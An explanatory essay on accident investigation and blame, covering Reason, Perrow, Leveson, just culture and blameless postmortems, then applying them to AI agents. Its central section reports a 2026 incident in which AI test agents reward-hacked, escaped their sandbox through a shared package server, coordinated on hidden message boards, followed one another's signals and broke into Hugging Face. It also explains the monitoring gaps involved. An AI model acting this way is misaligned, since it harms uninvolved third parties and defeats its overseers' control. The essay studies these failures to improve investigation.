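# Assigning cause when AI agents are involved in an organization's accidents

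## How accident investigators assign cause and blame

Accident investigators try to find out how and why a harmful event happened, usually so that an organization can prevent another. Their methods come mostly from aviation, nuclear power, chemical plants and hospitals, and were designed with human mistakes in mind. Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are AI models that choose a series of actions towards a goal someone has set and use tools to carry them out. Agents change code, move data and run experiments, often with little supervision, and some have caused serious incidents. An organization investigating such an incident has to decide how far the older methods still apply, which depends partly on what they assume about the person who made the mistake.

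### Four questions about a deleted database

In an invented case, an engineer at an online garden furniture company is asked late on a Friday to free up disk space by deleting an old test copy of the customer database. The engineer has two windows open, one connected to the test copy and the other to the live database, and types the command into the wrong one. The records of 40,000 customers disappear, and orders stop for four days. The two databases' names differ by one letter, and the engineer's account has permission to delete either. The nightly backup had stopped working six weeks earlier, but the warnings went to the mailbox of someone who had left the company.

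An accident raises four questions that people often treat as one: what caused it, what the company should change, who is to blame, and who pays. The misplaced command, the similar names, the broad permission and the broken backup all caused the event. Each is a contributing factor, meaning anything whose absence would have prevented the incident or made it less likely or less serious. The best remedy may address something other than the act that did the damage, because the company can quickly rename a database but cannot stop people from ever typing in the wrong window. Blame depends on what the engineer knew and what anyone could fairly have expected at the time. Customers will want refunds from the company whatever it decides about the engineer.

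European aviation law separates these questions. Under *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety events in civil aviation, the sole objective of reporting is to prevent accidents, not to attribute blame or liability. The regulation still allows third parties to bring civil claims under national law. An airline can therefore learn from a mechanic's report, decline to punish the mechanic, and still owe damages to a third party.

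To answer the first two questions, investigators commonly use root-cause analysis, which works back from a harmful event to the factors that must change to prevent another. *The problem with root cause analysis*, an article on patient safety, describes it as a range of tools from fields such as human factors research and safety science, rather than the single procedure its name suggests. The name also suggests a single root, but working back has no natural stopping point. The backup stayed broken because nobody read the warnings, nobody read them because the company had not replaced a colleague, and it had not replaced the colleague to save money. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2011) wrote that "almost anything can be declared the cause of an accident".

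What an investigator identifies as a cause depends heavily on their accident model, which is a general idea of how accidents happen. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* traces how a model's assumptions shape the investigation procedure and, through it, the results. One of its examples is the domino model of the 1930s, which describes an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person. An investigator who uses this model at the furniture company will conclude that an engineer was careless and may never ask about the backup.

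### Reason, Perrow and Leveson on why accidents happen

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, called this way of thinking the person approach and contrasted it with a system approach. Followers of the person approach attribute errors to forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and respond with posters, retraining and discipline. Followers of the system approach expect people to make errors even in the best organizations, and ask how and why the defences failed. Reason granted that blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying, and that it suits managers to separate a person's act from anything the institution did. He objected largely on practical grounds. The same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people, so an organization that removes the person leaves those circumstances in place for the next one. He also cited work on aviation maintenance in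 which about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless.

Reason's model has two kinds of cause. An active failure is the act closest to the harm, such as a wrong command. The people who commit active failures work in direct contact with the hazard, which safety researchers call the sharp end. A latent condition is a weakness already present in the organization that lets an active failure do harm. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders, managers and writers of procedures, and Reason stressed that these decisions need not have been mistaken. Some latent conditions, such as time pressure and understaffing, provoke errors, while others leave lasting holes in the defences. At the furniture company, the near-identical names provoked the error, and the backup that didn't work was a hole in the defences.

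Reason compared an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. With a working backup, the company would have lost an hour to the engineer's mistake. Anyone who checked the backup in the six weeks before the accident could have found that it was broken, whereas nobody can foresee which wrong command somebody will type, or when.

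That advice assumes that someone can see the weakness in advance. Perrow doubted that this was always possible. In 1979 he analysed the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and in 1984 he published *Normal Accidents*. His argument rests on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that staff cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest. Where a system has both, small failures combine unexpectedly and the effects spread before anyone can step in. Perrow called the result a normal accident because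 it is inherent in the system, however rarely it occurs.

Perrow also defined "normal accident" narrowly. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) wrote that in a normal accident "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. He therefore excluded both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima's operator eventually admitted that it had known of the earthquake and tsunami dangers and had chosen to ignore them. Perrow thought that management failures caused the Fukushima disaster and that complexity and coupling made it worse.

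The furniture company's accident is not a normal accident either, because letting a backup fail for six weeks is neglect. Suppose instead that the backup had worked, and that another team had, for good reasons, built a separate program that copied every change in the live database to the backup within a second. Nobody had realized that the program would also copy deletions. The engineer's command would then have destroyed both copies before anyone could react, and that would have been a normal accident.

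Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident could be catastrophic. Dulac and her co-authors consider this too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow looked at only one engineering remedy, redundancy, though he was right that extra safety devices add complexity and sometimes cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. For example, the furniture company could make every deletion reversible for 24 hours, which would work even if nobody had predicted how the next deletion would happen.

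Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the three, goes further and drops the assumption that an accident requires something to fail. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe as long as a controller, which may be a person or a piece of automation, keeps its behaviour within certain limits. The controller acts on a process model, which is its understanding of the system's current state, and uses feedback from the system to keep that model up to date. If feedback is missing, late or wrong, the model becomes inaccurate, and an action that makes sense according to the model can cause harm. Managers and regulators are controllers too. The control structure is the whole arrangement of people, rules and devices, including the instructions and feedback that pass between them.

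Leveson's example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with a liquid, ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic device then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare system, which trapped the gas, and pressure rose until the reactor burst. The protective devices had all worked as designed. The control-room staff had added heat when the reactor was already too hot. This looks less like a gross error given that they had no training in start-ups, they expected alarms and pressure swings at that stage, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone believed that the liquid and the catalyst could not react. Earlier tests had shown this, but the composition of the catalyst had since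 changed and nobody had tested it again.

Much the same analysis applies to the database case. The delete command worked as its programmers intended. The engineer thought the live database was the test copy, and nothing on the screen contradicted that. A red border around the live window would have provided the missing feedback.

It is harder to say how much better this view does in practice. Leveson, who invented it, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. In the one she rates most highly, at a fertilizer plant, an expert team using an established method of hazard analysis recommended 436 actions but missed a valve cutoff that contributed to a hydrogen fire.

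### Where to draw the line on blame

These models don't settle whether the furniture company should discipline its engineer. The company has a practical reason to be careful, because it needs the engineer to explain what happened, and people who expect punishment keep quiet. Offering leniency in exchange for disclosure is an old answer to this problem. Slides from the British trade union Prospect reproduce a 1940 notice from the production of Hurricane fighter aircraft, which said that a workman who voluntarily revealed a fault would be treated leniently, while one who concealed it might face serious consequences.

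This bargain is now called just culture. The European Union's regulation defines it as a culture that spares front-line staff and others from punishment for what they do, decide or fail to do, as long as this is "commensurate with their experience and training". The protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Under the preamble, punishment requires either wilful misconduct or both a "manifest, severe and serious disregard" of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility.

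The standard applies to the conduct, regardless of the damage. An engineer who makes the same slip at a company with a good backup has behaved no better. According to a declaration on just culture published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022), organizations should assess individuals against their training and experience, not by the outcome. This is difficult because, as Braun (2026) points out in *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure*, investigators already know the outcome, so they can easily pick out the one signal that mattered from the many that surrounded people at the time.

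Organizations typically sort conduct into three classes, as the *Just Culture Guide* (2017), used in Los Angeles County, does. Human error is a slip, such as typing in the wrong window. At-risk behaviour is a risky habit, such as when the engineer skips the check of the database name, as everyone in the team does, in the honest but mistaken belief that the risk is trivial. Reckless behaviour is taking a risk without that belief, such as when the engineer knows that the window is connected to the live database and that the backup doesn't work, but presses the key anyway to get home. The guide's response to a slip is to console and coach, though repeated slips may count as at-risk behaviour.

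For borderline cases, many organizations use the substitution test, which Johnston, a human factors specialist and training captain at Aer Lingus, proposed in 1995. The judges ask whether someone from the same work area with comparable qualifications and experience, seeing events as they unfolded, would probably have acted differently. If not, blaming the person serves only to hide faults in the system. If a comparable colleague would not have made the error, a guide from Vietnam Airlines has investigators first look for a cause in the system, such as insufficient training, and consider negligence only when they find none. The furniture company could easily run the test by showing the two windows to some colleagues late on a Friday and asking whether they could be sure of choosing the right one.

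Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks the main issue is who gets to draw the line, rather than where it falls. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of his book *Just Culture*, he discusses the European directive that preceded the 2014 regulation. It barred states from prosecuting people who reported incidents, except for gross negligence, but the state's own prosecutors and judges decide what counts as gross negligence. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) makes the related point that "gross negligence" and "wilful violations" are terms from regulation, not from the science of human performance. The problem is more acute inside a company. The engineer has reason to worry if the manager who left the backup unrepaired also decides whether the engineer was reckless.

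Organizations still need a line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, since few people would want them to tolerate sabotage. But Dekker's objection means that defining the line is of little use without a trusted person to apply the definition. Luxembourg, for instance, has a separate body to which people can take alleged breaches of just culture, according to its Direction de l'Aviation Civile. Dekker himself, in *A new Just Culture algorithm*, advises managers to ask first what is responsible for an accident, not who.

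Software companies have partly taken that advice. After an outage, many hold a blameless postmortem, a meeting and written review in which everyone assumes that colleagues acted with good intentions on the information they had. According to Atlassian's *How to run a blameless postmortem*, the team builds a shared timeline, the people involved walk through their work and reasoning, and the group agrees on fixes that a named manager approves. The review may still identify who made the mistake, but it removes the fear of a reprimand or dismissal so that people speak frankly. This approach is more generous than a just culture because it presumes good faith instead of sorting people into classes.

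In Atlassian's example, an engineer's error in a configuration file took down the whole company for 45 minutes and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company kept the engineer, added an automatic check on the file, and later took people out of the configuration process altogether. Critics object that the practice weakens accountability. Atlassian answers that people admit mistakes more readily when they are not afraid. This is plausible, but a single success story from a company that promotes the method is weak evidence for it.

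### The same mistake by an AI agent

All of these practices rely on assumptions about the frontline worker involved. The worker can be tired, hurried or afraid, and knows things that the investigators don't, which he or she can report or conceal. The worker also learns from the event and wants to avoid the sanctions that the organization can impose.

Now suppose the furniture company gives Friday's job to an AI agent. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer. The furniture company, which puts the agent to work, is the deployer, and the employee who instructs or supervises it is the operator. The operator asks the agent to free up disk space by deleting the old test copy. The agent lists the databases, finds two whose names differ by one letter, and deletes the live one.

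Much of this analysis also applies to accidents involving AI agents. The names, the permission and the backup are the same latent conditions as before, and the controller in Leveson's model could always be an automated system. The analysis is harder to apply where it relies on assumptions about the person.

James Reason listed fatigue, time pressure and inexperience among the conditions that provoke error. The agent was not tired or in a hurry. Something in its situation may still have led it to make the error, but a checklist written for people may not include it. An agent also has no job to fear losing, so a blameless postmortem's promise not to punish gives it no reason to be more candid.

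The European Union's regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, and its confidentiality rules exist to encourage that person to share knowledge they might otherwise withhold. The deployer of an agent may have a complete log of its commands, which is more than most investigators get from a human. The operator can also ask the agent why it chose that database and will receive a fluent answer, but the answer may not describe what actually produced the deletion, and offering leniency does not settle whether it does.

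The human engineer will probably check the window twice for years to come. An agent that starts a new task on Monday may retain nothing from Friday, unless someone has saved a note for it or the developer has changed the model. A change to the model, though, can reach every company that uses it. The furniture company cannot dock an agent's pay or take away its licence. It can switch the agent off, but people will disagree about whether that is punishing the agent or replacing faulty equipment.

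The definition of just culture is hard to interpret when applied to AI. It requires a person's conduct to be commensurate with their experience and training, and for an air traffic controller that means courses and supervised hours that an employer can look up. A developer "trains" a model in a different sense, by adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, note that just culture was designed to allow for the fallibility of human judgement, and they think it needs revision now that AI is entering the control room. They are mainly concerned about the controllers who work with AI. Controllers receive no formal training in how these systems work, so it would be hard to blame them for mishandling one.

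The substitution test is hard to apply because "comparable" could mean several things. The furniture company could imagine giving the task to the same model again, to a rival developer's model, or to the engineer who used to do the job, and the three might well behave differently.

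## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, put the agents to work and supervised them, so it was the developer, deployer and operator. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and nobody at OpenAI directed the attack.

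The public record of the breach is unusually full. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report that dates many of the agents' actions to the minute, along with its staff's main decisions. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what the agents did and wrote to one another during the attack. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They relied on data OpenAI gave them, and their counts cover only July 8 to 13.

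### Notes on a shared server

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In most cases the sandboxes were meant to keep the agents away from one another, and often from the internet. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that stored software packages. The server ran a program called Artifactory and could reach the internet to download packages. Many of the agents used the same login for it.

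On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server. On May 12 another agent was missing a file from a protein database. It left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it.

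From May 13 other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The shared login let the agents write to the server, so they did not need a security flaw. Starting the story here is somewhat arbitrary. Agents had written a file to the same server on April 20, and someone looking further back could start with OpenAI's decision to give them all one login.

On May 26, agents reached the internet through the package server for the first time, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same date, a team at OpenAI observed an agent using the board and saw instances of unauthorized internet access. No one at the company is known to have seen either earlier. OpenAI does not say in its technical report whom the team told.

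OpenAI kept training new models. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, it began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11. The model's agents could use the package server and read what earlier agents had written there. This was apparently the research model that later did most of the damage.

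### Two decisions to carry on

By late June, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. The company runs such tests before releasing a model, to decide what safeguards the model needs. On June 26, agents taking the test gained administrator access to the package server.

The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing machines on its research network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym agents, which were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

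That advice looks poor now, but anyone judging it already knows the outcome, which is the difficulty Braun described. An agent in ExploitGym is supposed to attack software, so some signs of an attack would have been expected. But probing OpenAI's own network was not part of the task, and the responders had found the agents doing it. OpenAI has published the staff's conclusion without their reasoning, so it is hard to run a substitution test on them.

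Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the package server, and it stopped working. On July 5 responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server and created an unauthorized user account. They took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' logins. On July 5 and 6 OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked the weak points it knew about and switched to a rebuilt server. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. On July 7 it approved a restart, and the evaluations resumed.

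According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed that fixing a flaw in a server had solved the problem. The rebuild also erased the message board, but only as a side effect, because the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or that communication among the agents mattered, although a team had seen the board in May and responders had in June. The leaders therefore treated the outage as a security problem, without the evidence that agents had been helping one another to get out.

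### The intrusion

OpenAI's researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with enough budget to run for days. The rebuilt server came online early on July 6, but agents reached the internet through it again just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC).

Later on July 8, agents set up new message boards by a different method. Wijk and colleagues traced the main one to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. They began to divide the work, with some looking for security flaws, some searching for logins and others handing out assignments.

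On July 9, agents took over a program run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, and later used it as a base for the attack. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early on July 11, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose secret credentials. That afternoon they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time. In under 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

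Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack accelerated on July 11, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, though some refused. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that had fewer safeguards in the test.

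In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. The agents' recorded reasoning suggests most of them were trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat without detection.

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected logins for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed code in one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The harm could have been far worse, since many other organizations build on what Hugging Face hosts.

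The attack weakened greatly around 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and his co-authors think an outside process ended those runs, not that the agents used up their budgets. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13, when OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked another company.

### How OpenAI found out

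Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model was behind it, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network. Shortly after noon on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the package server. That day, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research machines and read 956 stored secrets. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

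On July 20 the responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins and learned that it had already cancelled some in response to the attack. Other traces in the two companies' records also matched. OpenAI thus connected the breach to its own agents only with Hugging Face's help, a week after the attack ended. It disclosed its role on July 21.

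Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23 OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and on July 25 it ended all training and use of the model itself. It then found another checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) still running, and shut it down on July 29.

### Conditions before the attack

OpenAI had deliberately switched off several safeguards for the test. The test did not use the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests from OpenAI's customers, or the second model that OpenAI offers in its coding product to review risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a model that is repeatedly blocked will score below its real ability.

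OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before and between its actions. The monitors covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. The purpose of the test doesn't explain this gap, because a monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't have changed the agents' abilities, and so wouldn't have changed their scores.

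Many ExploitGym tasks could not be solved in the intended way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. An agent with an unsolvable task therefore had no permitted way to succeed. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its technical report, so outsiders cannot check the wording.

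The shared login's causal role is harder to determine. It made the first message board possible, and agents used it on June 26 to gain control of the package server. But OpenAI had removed it from new work before the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents built the second board without it. The login may still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board was open, and removing the login would not have undone anything the model had learned from training with it.

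### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue and later as the result of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of such behaviour.

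One is reward hacking, which means getting the score or reward for a task in a way its designers did not intend. In training, for example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. Such attempts became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

Another is persistence. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent because long, difficult jobs require it.

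OpenAI also lists unauthorized communication. It trains some agents to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to settings without that tool. The remaining pattern is that agents adopted goals from one another. For instance, one agent had held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system but ran it after another agent posted "GO" on the board.

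All four patterns describe what the agents did, but OpenAI attributes much of this conduct to how it trained them. It also lists the missing safeguards and its weak response to early warnings among the contributing factors. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 26 that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter article published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Both wordings mean that people might have acted sooner, but only the second implies that they ought to have.

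Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said more bluntly that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on them. By then, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

The remedies are just as broad. OpenAI is isolating high-risk work more strictly, with separate network barriers so that one failure does not open a way out. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It is also changing that training to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources.

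OpenAI is writing clearer rules for its staff on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of June 27, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. On September 16, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will investigate and disclose such cases and includes six reports of other unexpected or concerning behaviour.

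A company that changes its servers, its training and its chain of command all at once has good reason to do so after an accident like this. But nobody can tell from the list which change would have prevented the breach. Someone who had to explain the breach in a single sentence could defend any of these:

- The breach happened because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, let the work continue, and restarted the tests within three days of an outage that the agents had caused.
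- The breach happened because the test put tens of thousands of agents, many with unsolvable tasks, on a shared server with a route to the internet, while what some staff knew about the message board did not reach the leaders handling the outage.
- The breach happened because about 700 agents, under instructions to solve their tasks in one specified way, tried to cheat and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

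## The agent as a tool: the cause lies with the people who deployed it

Some people think investigators should treat AI agents as equipment and look for the causes of an agent's actions in the decisions of whoever built it, set it up and put it to work. They would not consider the agent's intentions, just as investigators don't consider a forklift's intentions when it runs into a shelf, but look at the driver, the brakes and the maintenance records.

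### Why findings should end in decisions

In *Don't Blame the Bot*, Trent (2026) sets out the reasoning for any company that uses agents. He grants that programmers specified both the goal and the method for older software, whereas an agent receives a goal and works out the method as it runs. But people still choose the goal, the tools, the account the agent uses, the data it can see, and whether someone must approve an irreversible step. If the agent picks a harmful method, Trent looks for the fault in those choices.

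One of his examples of a bad instruction, "Clean up the environment", is close to what the furniture company told its agent. His improved version tells the agent to delete only records older than 90 days, never to touch live data or backups, and to stop and ask if the number of rows exceeds a limit.

The argument also relies on the claim that only people and companies can respond to a finding. An agent cannot lose its job, pay for the damage or explain itself to a regulator. The developer can change the model, but only if people there decide to. Trent therefore wants an investigation to end with something a person or a company could have done differently. He points out that security teams don't accept "the script ran" as a finding. They want to know why the script's account had permission to delete a live database.

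Placing the cause with the people who deployed the agent suits root-cause analysis, whose purpose is to find what must change. That purpose gives investigators a reason to prefer some causes over others, but it doesn't rule out the agent's own behaviour as a cause.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, apply the same reasoning to the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach. They argue that a model's outputs result from human processes and decisions, and that OpenAI's decision-makers set the goals and the limits. They propose replacing "misalignment" with "AI model hazards", a term from their report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy that means "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" for which companies can be held accountable. Staff dismissing an alarm is a conventional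 failure of this kind, regardless of what triggered the alarm.

### Findings for the July 2026 breach

Nguyen and her co-authors list OpenAI's decisions from the first warning signs on May 26 to the final shutdown on July 29. The list wrongly puts 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board that responders found on June 27. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research counted those on the later board, in July, so the staff who let the test continue may have seen much less than the list suggests.

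The following table shows what an investigation of this kind could find and recommend.

| What people at OpenAI decided | Why it mattered | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| To give many agents one login for a server that could reach the internet | Agents on separate tasks could leave one another messages | Use separate logins, and give high-risk tests no route to the internet |
| To run the test without monitors that read the agents' reasoning | Nobody at OpenAI saw the agents plan the attack | Monitor every test in which agents have tools |
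| To run 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved | Agents that could not succeed looked for another way | Let agents report a broken task and stop |
| To let the test continue on June 27 | Two days later, agents were running their own code on the package server | Stop by default, and name the person who may overrule this |
| To restart the test on July 7 | Agents reached the internet again within a day | Before a restart, collect what every team has seen |

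OpenAI has since made or promised most of these changes. Its technical report contains good evidence that such choices mattered. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI also ran its models on ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its coding product, instead of the brief, generic instructions it uses when testing research models. With the product's setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it reassures customers, but the result also suggests that people could have prevented much of this behaviour without changing the model.

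The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues that a kill switch addresses the wrong problem, a machine too powerful to contain. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of test environments, security standards and liability rules.

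The breach supports her doubts about the switch. OpenAI could stop the test, but while the agents were attacking Hugging Face, it didn't know that it needed to.

Her conclusion that the models escaped because "someone left the door open" is less accurate. She herself reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the package server's software, which another company made. Still, OpenAI had caught agents breaking into that server only days earlier.

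### The case against "rogue" and "misaligned"

Nguyen and her co-authors think that the usual vocabulary helps OpenAI. If investigators start by asking why the model behaved as it did, the company can present the breach as novel and unforeseeable, and its managers' decisions receive little attention. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls talk of autonomy or intent "a convenient framing" that absolves the company while making its models seem unstoppable. Klonick likewise thinks that OpenAI's apology also served as an advertisement.

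In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led other agents astray. The list includes no people, although OpenAI selected the tasks and trained the models to persist, and some of its staff had known since May that an agent was using a message board.

The criticism applies more to "rogue" than to "misaligned", because "rogue" suggests that an agent threw off its makers' control for its own reasons. A developer may well be at fault for a misaligned agent, even if it did not intend the agent's behaviour. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), objects to human-like language because it hides the training. He thinks the agents were solving the kind of problem that people had repeatedly trained them to score well on. Someone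 could make the same criticism by saying that OpenAI trained a misaligned model.

Avoiding such language altogether also makes incidents harder to explain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios that it is extremely hard to discuss the incident without it. An investigator who cannot write that agents asked for help, shared logins and divided up the work will struggle to explain how hundreds of separate runs all attacked the same company.

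California sued OpenAI in November, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blames OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

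### Blaming the user: the Kiro dispute

Someone looking for the human decision behind an agent's action may also stop at a single employee or a wrong setting, as Amazon did after a disruption at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

In mid-December 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, a service that shows AWS customers their costs reportedly failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused the failure. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays the newspaper's account that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report.

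Amazon rejected the story. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the disruption extremely limited and said no customers had asked about it. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take.

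Even if Amazon's account is accurate, "user error" is an incomplete finding. The wrong permissions made the deletion possible but don't explain why it happened. An engineer with the same permissions might have repaired the environment instead of deleting it. If so, Amazon was wrong to call the agent's involvement a coincidence. Amazon has not published enough for anyone to run a substitution test.

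Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, also goes beyond the user. If that rule would have prevented the disruption, its absence was a contributing factor, and management was responsible for having such a rule. An analysis that stops at the user takes what Reason called the person approach.

Khlaaf suspects that OpenAI benefits from talk about its agents' autonomy. Amazon, which both designed Kiro and deployed it at AWS, blamed the user. It had the opposite incentive to OpenAI's, because customers are more likely to trust a coding agent if the user was at fault. Treating the agent as a tool therefore doesn't guarantee that an investigation will reach the people with the most power to prevent a recurrence. Kate Crawford, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), describes a "shell game" in which nobody can say whether the designer, the deployer, the business customer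 or the end user is responsible.

### Actions that nobody foresaw

Blaming management is more convincing, but management's decisions do not fully explain what the agents did. No one at OpenAI decided that agents should write messages to one another in folder names, which is how they rebuilt the message board on July 8. The decisions in the table also applied to tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the main board.

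People who hold this view can reply that nobody has to foresee the exact act if the type of hazard is known. The furniture company could not have predicted that its agent would confuse two particular databases one Friday, but it could easily have known that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing and that this one had permission to delete the live database.

The California complaint depends on this distinction. It alleges both that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The two claims are consistent if the first is about particular acts and the second is about a type of hazard.

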